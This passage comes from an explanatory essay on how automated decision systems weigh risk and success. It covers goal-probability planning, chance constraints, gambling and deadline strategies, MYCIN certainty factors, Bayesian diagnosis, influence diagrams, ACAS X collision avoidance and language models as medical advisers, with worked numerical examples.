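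Starting from zero gives the correct probability of 0.771, but a program that picks any action with the top score could still recommend staying every day. A day's rest leaves the chance of success unchanged, so staying also scores 0.771.

Kolobov and colleagues avoid this by ranking strategies first by their probability of reaching the goal. If two strategies are equally likely to reach it, they rank the one with the lower expected cost higher, counting cost only over attempts that reach the goal. If every day in camp costs something, climbing ranks above waiting indefinitely.

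The ranking is strict, so a strategy with a 77.1 per cent chance beats one with a 77.0 per cent chance even if it costs a thousand times as much. Estimated probabilities are seldom equal, so a small error in them can decide the choice before cost is considered. A designer might reasonably treat differences smaller than the likely error as ties.

An alternative is to assign a finite penalty to failure and minimise the expected cost. Kolobov and colleagues prove that above a certain penalty this gives the same strategies as the strict ranking. Lower penalties can give poor results. In their example, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a program could choose either. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to pick the penalty, but 500 was high enough in all their test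 problems. Solving the penalty version was also at least ten times faster.

The theory treats death like any other failure, which makes it a poor basis for advice about survival. A dead end is any state from which the goal cannot be reached, so a climber who has turned back for good counts the same as one who has fallen to their death. Kolobov and colleagues equate the best chance of reaching the summit with the lowest chance of a fatal accident, but the two are the same only if death is the only way to fail. In the opening example, going has the better chance of success but is also the only choice that can kill. A designer who wants to protect life must make survival the goal or set a separate limit on the risk of death.

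### Limiting the risk

*Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 2013) describes programs that look for a plan whose probability of success is at least 1 − ε, with ε chosen by the user. The idea comes from engineers who specify a maximum failure rate over some period of use when they cannot, or would rather not, put a value on every outcome. Such a program builds a plan with branches, such as one for an open road and one for a closed road. It multiplies the probabilities along each branch, then adds the results for the branches that reach the goal. It works on the most probable unfinished branch first and can stop once the total reaches 1 − ε.

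Despite the word "safe", ε limits the chance of any kind of failure, not only death. A climber who required at least a 70 per cent chance of reaching the summit would have to go, because waiting gives only a 40 per cent chance, even though waiting is the only choice that cannot kill him. Limiting the risk of death would require a separate ε.

Capping the chance of failure, rather than minimising it, can also make a strategy bolder. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, argues that strategies with the lowest possible chance of failure can be too conservative. He simulated a robot with slightly unreliable steering that had to cross a walled area with two obstacles. Under the strategy with the lowest failure rate, the robot usually took a long detour. A second strategy minimised the cost of successful trips while keeping the chance of a collision to at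 most 5 per cent. Under that strategy, the robot more often took the shorter, riskier side of one obstacle.

| Results of 100,000 simulated trips | Lowest failure rate | Failure limited to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a successful trip | 19.34 | 16.10 |
| Collisions | 9 | 3,014 |

The looser rule cut the cost of a successful trip by 17 per cent but caused over 300 times as many collisions. That might be acceptable for a robot that bumps into furniture, but not for one carrying patients. If taking more risk improves its result, an optimising program will take as much as the limit allows, so the limit should be no higher than the risk people will accept.

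The best strategy under such a limit can be a lottery, as it is in Otsubo's method. With a 1 per cent limit on death, the climber could go with a probability of one in five and otherwise wait. His overall risk of death would be exactly 1 per cent, and his chance of success would rise from 40 to 46 per cent. But if he draws "go", he faces a 5 per cent risk of death. Someone who wants the limit to apply to each actual climb should rule out lotteries.

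### Keeping a way back

A strategy can sometimes combine a guarantee with a good average. Randour and colleagues' commuter can also drive, which takes 33 minutes on average but 71 in heavy traffic. If he must never take more than an hour, he can't drive. Cycling always meets that limit but takes 45 minutes every day.

If he always waited for the train, he would break the one-hour rule in rare cases. But he can go to the station, wait through a few delays and then return home for his bicycle. If the walk home takes two minutes, he can wait three times and still reach work by bicycle in 58 minutes. He will need the bicycle only about once in 10,000 trips, so his average travel time is about 37.3 minutes, almost the same as if he always waited for the train.

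A program can find this kind of strategy in two stages. It first removes every action that would make the guarantee impossible to keep, as in the elimination procedure above. It then chooses the remaining strategy with the best average. The result depends on knowing the last moment at which it is still possible to turn back. For the commuter, that moment comes after the third wait. Climbers set a fixed turn-back time for the same purpose and head down at that hour even if the summit is near.

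The method is much less useful when the safe choice has to be made at the start. The climber in the opening example risks death as soon as he sets out, so he can never try for the summit and still be sure of surviving.

### When the best chance is to stake everything

Maximising the chance of reaching a goal can require very large risks. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this in a book on gambling, which Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* explains through a simple game. A gambler makes even-money bets until she reaches a target or has nothing left. In "timid play" she bets one unit each time. In "bold play" she bets all she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

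Suppose she has 8 units and needs 16. Bold play is then a single bet, and her chance of success is p, the chance of winning it. If she makes equal smaller bets instead, her chance of reaching 16 is 1 / (r^k + 1), where r is (1 − p) / p and k is the number of consecutive losses that would ruin her.

| Size of each bet | 45% chance of winning a bet | 55% chance of winning a bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 17% | 83% |
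| 2 units | 31% | 69% |
| 4 units | 40% | 60% |
| 8 units | 45% | 55% |

At a 45 per cent chance of winning, each bet loses a tenth of the stake on average. A gambler who bets single units plays about 53 times, so she stakes about 53 units in all and loses 5.3 on average. The bold gambler stakes 8 units once and loses 0.8 on average. Small bets lose more because the total amount staked is larger. At a 55 per cent chance of winning, the odds favour the gambler, and making many small bets increases the chance that she will finish ahead.

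Siegrist proves that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are against the gambler. When the odds favour her and there is a minimum bet, betting the minimum each time is best. If the odds favour her and she may bet arbitrarily small amounts, she can bring her chance of success as close to certainty as she likes.

Bold play is sensible for someone who needs 16 units to pay for a life-saving operation and for whom 15 are as useless as none. For most people, keeping 8 units is much better than losing them. A system that scores only whether the target is reached will still recommend the bet, because not betting has no chance of reaching 16. The designer therefore has to check that missing the target is equally bad however much is left.

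A deadline makes this behaviour more extreme. Sid Browne's 1999 paper *Reaching Goals by a Deadline* gives an exact strategy for an investor who wants the best chance of having a sum b by a fixed date. He can move money at any moment between cash and a risky asset with a positive expected return. If cash earns no interest, the amount he should hold in the risky asset is

b × φ(z) / (σ × √τ), with z = Φ⁻¹(x / b)

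In the formula, x is the investor's current wealth, τ is the number of years left and σ is the asset's volatility, which measures how much its price varies in a year. Φ⁻¹ converts the fraction x / b into a position on the standard bell curve, and φ is the curve's height at that position. With a volatility of 20 per cent, the formula gives these holdings, as multiples of his wealth.

| Time left | Has half the goal | Has 90% of the goal |
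|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| One month | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| One day | 76 | 19 |

The position grows because prices have less time to move. A typical price change is about 20 per cent in a year but only 1 per cent in a day. An investor who must double his money by tomorrow has to borrow many times what he owns so that a 1 per cent change is enough.

If the asset's expected return is 6 per cent a year, the strategy gives an investor with half the goal a 62 per cent chance of reaching it with a year left, and a 51 per cent chance with a day left. If he fails, he ends with nothing. The formula assumes that he can trade continuously and borrow without limit or cost, which no real investor can do.

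Other decisions with a fixed target and a deadline have the same structure. A program scored only on whether climbers reach the summit before nightfall will recommend riskier routes as the light fades, because the slower, safer ones can no longer succeed. A penalty for bad outcomes, or a separate limit on the risk of death, would prevent this.

### One success or many

A person making a single attempt wants it to succeed, but an organisation with limited resources may prefer more attempts, each with a lower chance, if they produce more successes in total. Turoff (1967) examines this conflict for military and commercial planners in *A Heuristic Compromise Between Probability of Success and Limited Resources*.

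Suppose a planner has N units of a resource and spends n on each attempt, which gives each attempt a probability of success P(n). The expected number of successes is N × P(n) / n. Turoff's compromise is to choose the n that maximises the product of the chance of a single success and the number of successes. Since N does not affect the answer, this means maximising

P(n)² / n

If each unit used in an attempt is an independent try with the same chance of success, the compromise always gives each attempt about a 71.5 per cent chance of success. For example, a rescue service might have 60 flights to search for missing boats, each with a 20 per cent chance of finding a boat.

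| Flights per boat | Boats searched for | Chance of finding each boat | Boats found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20% | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 74% | 7.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 89% | 5.4 |

Six flights per boat is closest to Turoff's compromise. The crew of a boat the service is already searching for would prefer ten. If there are 60 missing boats, sending one flight for each saves the most people, though each crew has only a 20 per cent chance of being saved.

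Turoff derives the product from several assumptions, including that both aims matter equally and that changing the units of measurement should not change the answer. He offers this point as a reference for an analyst who does not know the decision maker's exact preferences, without claiming that anyone should operate there. If single successes matter more than the total, the planner should spend at least this much on each attempt. If the total matters more, the planner should spend at most this much.

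The method also leaves out what happens when an attempt fails, so it treats a rescue crew that returns without finding anyone the same as one that crashes. When failure can kill, the planner has to count the deaths separately, as in the example of the 20 climbs.

### A survival case on Mars

In *Active Mission Success Estimation through PHM-Informed Probabilistic Modelling*, Short and Van Bossuyt present a method for recalculating a mission's chance of success while the mission is under way. They adapted it from techniques for predicting machine failures. Their test case, inspired by Andy Weir's novel *The Martian*, is an astronaut stranded on Mars who must survive 550 Martian days until rescue. During about the last 45 of those days, he must drive about 4,200 kilometres to the pick-up point.

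The astronaut starts with 400 days of rations at 1,500 kilocalories a day. He also grows potatoes, which supply another 850 a day once the farm is running. The model tracks his food, sleep, injuries and exposure to radiation and extreme temperatures, and calculates how each planned task affects his survival. Driving and going outside in a spacesuit cause visible dips in the survival rate.

On day 350 of the test scenario, he loses half his food. If he changes nothing, he begins to run out around day 503 and is almost certain to have starved by day 543. Short and Van Bossuyt then tested a few weeks of rest combined with a reduced ration (given as 1,115 kilocalories a day in one place and 1,150 in another). With these changes, the food lasts until rescue, but his weight falls from 85 kilograms to about 50, close to the 48 at which he starves in the model.

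The method therefore finds a workable plan quickly, but the standard for accepting a plan is weak. Short and Van Bossuyt call a plan acceptable if its average momentary survival rate is at least 0.95. They chose this figure partly because they knew the original plan, with no food loss, exceeded it. Yet they estimate that only about 6 per cent of astronauts following that plan would be rescued.

The two figures differ so much because small risks add up over 550 days. A constant daily risk of death of about 0.5 per cent reduces the chance of surviving the whole mission to 6 per cent. If 0.95 were a daily survival rate, the chance of lasting 550 days would be less than one in a trillion. A survival plan should be judged by the chance of surviving to the end, which the method also calculates.

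The plan's two aims, rescue and science, can also conflict. The astronaut spends up to two hours a day on scientific work because his time on Mars is so valuable, but this uses energy when food is his greatest problem. A rule that maximised his chance of rescue would allow an experiment only if it did not reduce that chance, while an expected-value rule could allow some risk for the sake of the science.

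### What remains of a guarantee when the model is wrong

A guarantee of survival holds only for the events in the model. If the climber's camp is exposed to avalanches that the model omits, waiting is not safe. If each wait carries a 1 per cent risk of death from an avalanche, his chance of surviving 20 waits is about 82 per cent, although the system classifies each one as safe.

One advantage of the guaranteed-survival rule over the others is that it doesn't depend on how probable the listed events are. If the estimated risk of death from going is 5 per cent but the real risk is 15 per cent, a chance constraint of 10 per cent would wrongly let the climber go, while the guaranteed-survival rule would still recommend waiting. A designer who trusts the list of possible events more than their probabilities therefore has a good reason to prefer guaranteed survival.

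Even when each probability in a plan is correct, the plan's overall chance of success can be wrong if the system treats related events as independent. Goldman and Boddy's example is a skier who can try a second road if snow has closed the first. There is a 10 per cent chance of a blizzard. Each road is open 10 per cent of the time in a blizzard and 99.9 per cent of the time otherwise, or about 91 per cent of the time overall. Because a blizzard usually closes both roads, the chance that at least one is open is about 92 per cent. Treating the roads as independent would give about 99 per cent, so a plan that fails about 8 per cent of the time would seem to meet a 5 per cent limit on failure. Checking for shared causes of failure is most important for backup plans, because whatever makes the main plan fail often makes the backup fail too.

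One way to allow for error is to require a strategy to work under several models. Randour and colleagues describe methods for finding a single strategy with guaranteed performance in each of several environments, such as normal conditions, a minor failure and a major failure. The user does not need to know in advance which environment applies. For the climber, the models might include one in which the weather worsens early and another in which the radio fails. Each added model can rule out more strategies, and eventually none may be left. The strategy also does not protect against anything that all the models leave out.

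### When no option is safe

Suppose waiting in camp now carries a 3 per cent risk of death, while its chance of success is still 40 per cent. Neither choice satisfies the guaranteed-survival rule or a 1 per cent chance constraint. The system should report that no option meets the limit and state the lowest risk available. If it raised the limit on its own, the climber might take "wait" to mean that he was safe.

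The nearest substitute for guaranteed survival is to choose the option with the lowest risk of death and use the chance of success only to break ties. Here that option is waiting, which lowers the risk of death by 2 percentage points and the chance of success by 30. Under the expected-value rule, waiting is worthwhile only if L is above 15. A climber who sets L at 10 should wait when the camp is safe but go when it carries the 3 per cent risk, because waiting then reduces his risk of death by less.

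Holding back can also be the most dangerous choice. If a patient has a 10 per cent chance of surviving without an operation and a 60 per cent chance with one, operating is much safer, even though 40 per cent of such patients die after the operation. A designer who assumes that nobody dies because of waiting would build a system that advises against operating. The table of outcomes therefore needs a figure for deaths under "wait" as well as under "go", even when nobody would blame the surgeon for waiting.

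## Turning evidence into a recommendation

The rules described so far require a known probability of the feared event, or at least a list of possible outcomes. A working system has to derive these from symptoms, sensor readings or a typed description. Designers do this in several ways, and different methods can produce opposite advice from the same evidence.

To compare the methods, suppose a patient with stomach pain comes to a clinic where 2 per cent of such patients have appendicitis. His pain has moved to the lower right of his abdomen, which is five times as common in patients with appendicitis as in the others. Pressing there hurts, which is three times as common in patients with appendicitis. Statisticians call these multiples likelihood ratios. As in the earlier threshold example, the clinic operates when the risk is 10 per cent or more. The figures are illustrative.

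### Rules with certainty factors

MYCIN, the Stanford antibiotic program, stored its medical knowledge as about 500 rules of the form "if this evidence, then this conclusion". For example, if bacteria take up a certain stain and grow in clumps, they may be staphylococci. Most rules carried a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, stresses that this number measures a change in belief. A positive factor means that the evidence makes the conclusion more credible, but it does not measure how credible the conclusion is overall.

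If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as

x + y − x × y

Factors of 0.5 and 0.3 combined to give 0.65. If a rule relied on a conclusion that was uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the conclusion's factor. A rule with a factor of 0.4 that relied on a conclusion held at 0.6 contributed 0.24.

MYCIN treated a conclusion as unknown unless its certainty factor exceeded 0.2. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the program's developers, says they added this cut-off to stop the program from pursuing weak leads and asking the doctor needless questions. They also used a cut-off to decide whether treatment should cover a particular organism, reasoning that doctors likewise add up small clues and then judge whether the total is enough.

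Near a cut-off, one weak rule can change the result. Two rules with factors of 0.1 combine to 0.19, and a third such rule raises the total to 0.27. Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, used factors as small as 0.05. In a 1976 email, his colleague Bill Clancey objected that nobody had a sure sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1. He also worried that several weak rules might together support a conclusion based on a combination of findings that made no medical sense for the patient.

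For the patient in the clinic, the result depends on what the expert means by a factor. An expert who feels that the findings suggest appendicitis fairly strongly might choose 0.5 and 0.3, and the total of 0.65 easily passes the cut-off. MYCIN's creators originally defined a positive factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

(probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

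On its own, the moved pain raises the risk from 2 to 9.3 per cent, a factor of 0.074. The tenderness raises it from 2 to 5.8 per cent, a factor of 0.038. The combined factor is 0.11, so the program would ignore appendicitis. But if the two findings are independent evidence, the patient's risk is 23 per cent.

*Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) shows that certainty factors can rank two diseases in the wrong order. Suppose evidence raises the probability of one disease from 80 to 90 per cent and of another from 20 to 80 per cent. The first disease is more probable, but its factor is 0.5 and the second's is 0.75. A system that compared these factors with a risk threshold of 0.6 would act only on the less probable disease, although both probabilities exceed 60 per cent.

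Under the original definition, the result also depends on the order of the evidence. In Heckerman's example, a hypothesis starts at 40 per cent and has factors of 0.7 and −0.5. Applying the positive factor first gives a probability of 41 per cent, while applying the negative one first gives 76 per cent. He fixes the definition by basing factors on likelihood ratios. In one version, a likelihood ratio of R becomes a factor of (R − 1) / (R + 1), so the patient's two findings have factors of 0.67 and 0.5, which combine to 0.875. That corresponds to a risk of 23 per cent in this clinic but 87 per cent on a ward where 30 per cent of patients have appendicitis. Anyone using even a consistent factor must therefore combine it with a base rate before comparing the result with a threshold.

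Many of MYCIN's certainty factors also included a judgement about harm. One rule suggested treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas*, although other organisms could cause the infection. The developers gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A designer who then applied a threshold based on the harms of acting and waiting would count the danger of *Pseudomonas* twice.

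MYCIN nevertheless chose treatments about as well as experts did, and an experiment by Clancey and Greg Cooper in 1979 helps to explain why. They reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. With only four non-negative values left, the treatment changed in one case. With three values, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases but the treatment changed in only three. One drug often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could misjudge the organism and still recommend the right drug. Similar errors are more likely to change the recommendation when the choice is between operating and waiting.

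### Bayesian scoring

Bayes's theorem combines the base rate with the evidence directly. It works with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after = odds before × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

The patient's odds start at 2/98. Multiplying by 5 and by 3 gives odds of 0.306, which is a probability of 0.306 / 1.306, or about 23 per cent. This is above the 10 per cent threshold, so the system recommends operating.

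Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose the pain moves in 50 per cent of patients with appendicitis and 10 per cent of those without it, and that 60 per cent of patients with appendicitis and 20 per cent of those without it are tender.

| Out of 10,000 patients | With appendicitis | Without | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Pain has moved | 100 | 980 | 9.3% |
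| Pain has moved and pressing hurts | 60 | 196 | 23.4% |

The last row is based on the assumption that, within each group, patients whose pain has moved are no more likely to be tender than the rest. But both findings may reflect the same inflamed spot. If every patient whose pain has moved is also tender, checking for tenderness rules nobody out. The counts stay at 100 and 980 and the risk at 9.3 per cent, so the right advice is not to operate. A program that multiplies the two ratios will still report 23 per cent and recommend an operation.

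The mistake does little harm for this patient, because the real risk of 9.3 per cent is so close to the threshold. But a third finding that repeats the first, also with a ratio of 3, would raise the reported risk to 48 per cent without changing the real risk. Rules with certainty factors have the same weakness, since they also count repeated evidence as if it were new.

The Leeds program used this method to compare each new patient with records of earlier ones. In its 1971 trial of 304 patients, the disease it ranked first was correct in 91.8 per cent of cases, compared with 79.6 per cent for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. Adams, Chan and colleagues then tested it in eight centres, using records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries (*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, 1986). Sutton tried it at three Scottish hospitals (*How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*,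 1989).

| Trial | Cases run through the program | Program correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1971 | 304 | 91.8% | 79.6% |
| Eight centres, 1986 | 5,739 | 68.2% | 45.6% before the system arrived, 65.3% after |
| Three Scottish hospitals, 1989 | 6,962 | 48–59% | 65% |

The doctors in the table differ in experience. The 1986 figures are for the first doctor to see each patient, usually a junior one. Adams and colleagues say their results fell short of those from Leeds because more experienced doctors had collected the findings there. A Bayesian program's results depend heavily on who judges findings such as whether a patient's abdomen is tender.

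The calculation was only part of the reason doctors improved so much in 1986. In four of the centres, some doctors used only a standard form that prompted them to record the relevant findings, and their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent. Doctors with both the form and the computer reached 64.8 per cent, so the form alone achieved more than half of the gain. Doctors also left the diagnosis blank in 2 per cent of cases instead of 14, and the trial counted a blank as an error.

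Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes's formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. His results are a strong argument against letting this program replace a doctor's diagnosis. They are weaker evidence about advice on whether to act, because all three trials scored the program on the disease it ranked first. At a 23 per cent risk of appendicitis, some other explanation is more probable but the clinic should still operate, so a program can give the right advice even when the disease it ranks first is wrong.

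### Influence diagrams

One remedy for repeated evidence is to tell the program which findings depend on each other. A belief network does this with a diagram in which arrows link related facts. An arrow from "pain has moved" to "pressing hurts" makes the program use the probability that pressing hurts among patients whose pain has moved. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, argue that such networks overcome many of the limits of certainty factors. Shortliffe helped create certainty factors, so his support for replacing them carries some weight.

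An influence diagram adds decisions and the resulting harms to the network. For the patient, it would contain the disease, the two findings, the decisions whether to order a scan and whether to operate, and the harm that follows. The program calculates the expected harm of each available choice and recommends the choice with the least. The table uses the harms and the test from the earlier threshold example.

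| Expected harm | Findings independent (23.4% risk) | Second finding repeats the first (9.3% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 2.11 | 0.83 |
| Operate | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Scan first and follow the result | 0.46 | 0.36 |

Scanning first is the best option in both columns. Because the system can now recommend a scan, the mistake that reversed its advice between operating and waiting no longer matters. This holds only if the scan's errors are not linked to the earlier findings.

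Regan (2013), in *Normative Engineering Risk Management Systems*, applies influence diagrams to offshore oil platforms. His design covers diagnosing a fault, predicting how the physical system will change, gathering information and deciding what to do. A single diagram shows how these tasks fit together, but Regan finds it more effective to model and solve each task separately. He places the result inside a real-time expert system and uses conventional methods for tasks where probability calculations offer no substantial benefit.

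Predicting change matters because a fault can get worse during an inspection. Suppose a gas alarm sounds on a platform and there is a 3 per cent chance of a real leak. Shutting down costs 1 unit, an inspection costs 0.1 and an explosion costs 100. The inspection always reveals whether there is a leak, but it takes an hour. Ignoring a real leak always leads to an explosion.

| Expected cost | 20% chance that a leak explodes within the hour | 40% chance |
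|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Shut down now | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inspect, then shut down if there is a leak | 0.72 | 1.32 |

The system should send an inspector in the slower case and shut the platform down at once in the faster one, even though the probability of a leak is the same in both.

Building such a diagram takes a lot of expert time. *R&D Analyst* (2013) describes obtaining and representing expert knowledge as a bottleneck, and suggests that the method is worthwhile when this effort is spread over many similar decisions. An oil platform meets this condition because it faces the same kinds of faults for decades.

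### Policies computed in advance

There is no time for a long calculation when two aircraft are on a collision course, so designers can work out the advice beforehand and store it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) compares two systems that tell pilots how to avoid a collision. The older one, TCAS, follows rules. It projects both aircraft forward at constant speed and direction, checks whether climbing or descending would separate them more, and picks the mildest instruction that leaves enough vertical distance. As air traffic increased, TCAS began to issue many needless alerts. Engineers struggled to correct this because changing one rule could affect safety in ways that were hard to predict.

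Its successor, ACAS X, replaces most of this reasoning with a large table of numbers. The version that gives vertical instructions describes each encounter by five quantities:

- the difference in altitude
- the vertical speed of the pilot's own aircraft
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the time until the two are dangerously close horizontally
- the previous advisory

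*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 advisories, such as a limit on how fast to climb, plus "Clear of Conflict", which means no action is necessary. A version of ACAS X for drones, ACAS Xu, can also recommend turns. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), it chooses a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn, based on seven quantities, including the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft.

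The designers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, so the system does any of these only when the expected reduction in danger is worth the disturbance. The description includes the previous advisory because, as *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains, the program needs it to penalise a change of instruction.

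A method called dynamic programming fills the table by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. In a much smaller example, a collision carries a penalty of 100 and an advisory a penalty of 1. Ten seconds before the aircraft would meet, the intruder is either converging or clear. If it is converging, the chance of a collision is 50 per cent without an advisory and 5 per cent with advice to climb. Twenty seconds before, nobody can tell which it will be, but the chance that it will be converging is 10 per cent. Climbing that early leaves only a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision.

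| Situation | Cost of silence | Cost of advising a climb | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds left, converging | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 | Climb |
| 10 seconds left, clear | 0 | 1 | Silence |
| 20 seconds left, not yet known | 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6 | 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.1 | Silence |

The program fills in the first two rows before the third because the score for staying silent at 20 seconds depends on the best choice at 10. Silence is better at 20 seconds because the system can still advise a climb later if needed. Katz and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a simplified version of the real policy. When two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, the system may wait until it is clear whether the intruder will pass above or below.

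The real calculation has many more situations and assumes that the intruder may speed up or slow down at random and that the pilot's response time varies. The designers divide each quantity into steps to keep the number of situations manageable. The steps must be fine enough to capture important differences but coarse enough that the table can be computed and carried on board.

During a flight, the system looks up the stored values instead of repeating the calculation. Sensors are imperfect, so it assigns a probability to each situation the aircraft might be in and uses those probabilities to compute a weighted average of the values. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the intruder is converging with 10 seconds left, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 50 = 5 for silence and 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 for a climb. The system therefore advises a climb even though the intruder is probably clear. With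 these penalties, a climb is the better choice whenever the probability of convergence exceeds 1/45, or about 2.2 per cent, although the table does not list this threshold.

Some considerations are hard to build into the table, so ACAS X adds penalties during the flight, for example to discourage a descent close to the ground. If there are several intruders, it finds the worst result of each manoeuvre across all of them and picks the manoeuvre whose worst result is least bad. With one intruder on each side at equal distances, it can recommend no turn.

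Such a system may issue no advisory even when a collision is imminent. If no manoeuvre can prevent the collision, an advisory adds a penalty without any benefit, so issuing none scores better. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) reports this problem in a model based on an early ACAS X prototype, which tended to advise "Clear of Conflict" just before an unavoidable near-collision. When less than six seconds remained before the encounter, the researchers worked around the problem by using the advice the model would give at six seconds.

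A hospital could build a similar table for the patient with stomach pain, listing the best advice for each combination of current risk, hours since the pain began and previous advice. Filling in the table would require a good model of how appendicitis develops from hour to hour, with and without treatment. Aircraft motion is much easier to model, which is one reason the method suits aviation.

### Learned models

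Learned models do not need experts to write rules or likelihood ratios. If the patients in the training cases whose pain had moved always had tenderness too, a model can learn that the second finding adds no information, and put the patient's risk near 9 per cent. It can also use combinations of findings that no expert has described, and some models accept scans or written notes. These abilities help to explain why the neural networks for appendicitis were very accurate.

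A learned model's output may look like a probability but not match the real risk among the patients it is used on. Developers often train on equal numbers of patients with and without a disease, because rare cases are otherwise hard to learn from. If the findings are independent, a model trained this way would give the patient odds of 1 × 5 × 3, or a 94 per cent risk of appendicitis, when his real risk in the clinic is 23 per cent. With only the first finding, it would report 83 per cent when the real risk is 9.3 per cent. The model would still rank patients correctly, so testing how well it ranks them would not reveal the mistake. Developers can correct the figure if they know the disease's base rates in the training data and in the clinic, but a clinic that compares the uncorrected figure with its threshold will operate on many patients when it should not.

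Learned models can also replace a precomputed table. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* describes neural networks that reproduce the advice of collision avoidance systems using much less storage. Deep reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error in simulation, without dividing each quantity into steps. Katz and colleagues warn that such techniques are often brittle and need careful tuning to produce safe advice. An engineer can inspect a table's stored value for any situation, but a network can give a different answer between two situations that both passed a test, so the engineer needs additional methods to check the situations in between.

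### Language models as advisers

A patient using a language model can mention that his pain gets worse when his car goes over a bump, even if the designers did not anticipate that detail. The model can also follow up with questions about anything unclear. For someone with no doctor nearby, this may be far more useful than a scoring program that needs findings he cannot supply.

The model generates its reply by repeatedly selecting a likely next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to produce replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. This can produce good medical advice, but it does not require the model to start from the clinic's base rate, weigh the findings and compare the result with a stated threshold. A reply that recommends going to hospital might reflect a high estimate of the risk, or a low estimate combined with a very low threshold for acting.

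When a model reports its confidence, the figure may refer to either the diagnosis or the recommendation. Suppose it recommends an operation with 90 per cent confidence. If the patient's risk of appendicitis is 23 per cent, that confidence could be justified, because the risk is well above the 10 per cent threshold for operating. But someone who read the 90 per cent as the risk of appendicitis would overstate it almost fourfold. The opposite mistake, reading confidence in the diagnosis as confidence in the recommendation, is more dangerous. If the model is 77 per cent confident that the patient does not have appendicitis, a reader may take that as advice to wait, although a 23 per cent risk is high enough to operate.

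Developers can also obtain a number without asking the model to state one. They can read the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as the next word, but this measures how likely the word is to follow that particular question, and rephrasing the question may change it. Or they can ask the same question ten times and count the answers. If eight replies recommend operating, the 80 per cent shows only how consistent the model is, because all ten replies may share the same mistake, such as treating two descriptions of one sore spot as separate evidence.

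A model can give a fluent, correct explanation that is not the basis for its recommendation. For example, it may correctly explain that tenderness in the lower right of the abdomen suggests appendicitis, yet give the same advice when the user deletes the tenderness from the description. From the explanation alone, a doctor can judge whether it is plausible, but not whether the model relied on it. An easy way to find out which facts affect the advice is to change one at a time and ask again.

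A designer should ask the model for the probability of a precisely defined event, such as a surgeon confirming appendicitis within 48 hours. Separate software should then compare this probability with the threshold for acting, so that the model's own caution doesn't also influence the recommendation. As with any other design, the designer still needs to check the output against real patients' outcomes.

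A designer can also limit the language model to turning the patient's description into a list of findings, and leave the calculation to a Bayesian program. The doctor can then correct a finding that the model misread and see how the risk changes. This gives up some of the language model's main advantage, because the Bayesian program cannot use the bump in the road unless someone has worked out a likelihood ratio for it.

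### The designs compared

| Design | What it needs | What it can explain | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with certainty factors | Experts who write rules and give each one a strength | Which rules led to the conclusion | Mixes probability with harm, ignores base rates and counts repeated evidence twice |
| Bayesian scoring | A base rate, and the frequency of each finding with and without the disease | How much each finding raised or lowered the risk | Overstates the risk when findings overlap, and misjudges it when local patients or doctors differ from those in the records |
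| Influence diagram | Probabilities, links between findings, available choices and the cost of each result | Why acting, waiting or testing has the lowest expected cost | Omits a link or an option, or takes too much expert time to build |
| Policy computed in advance | A model of how the situation changes, a cost for each result and a manageable number of situations | The expected cost of each action in the current situation | Gives poor advice when events depart from the model, and may fall silent when no action can help |
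| Learned model | Many past cases with known outcomes, similar to the cases it will meet | Often little beyond which inputs change the score | Gives scores that do not match the local risk, or behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar cases |
| Language model | A description of the case in ordinary words | A readable argument, which may not be the basis for the advice | Hides its threshold, and states a confidence that may not refer to the feared event |

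## Checking that the probability can be trusted at the threshold

An error in a probability changes the advice only if it moves the case across the threshold. Suppose a hospital recommends surgery when the risk of appendicitis reaches 10 per cent, as in the earlier examples, and its program gives the wrong probability for two patients.

| Stated risk | Real risk | Size of error | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
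| 60% | 90% | 30 points | Operate, which is right |
| 8% | 12% | 4 points | Wait, which is wrong |

A measure of average accuracy counts the 30-point error as the worse one, although it makes no difference to the patient's treatment.

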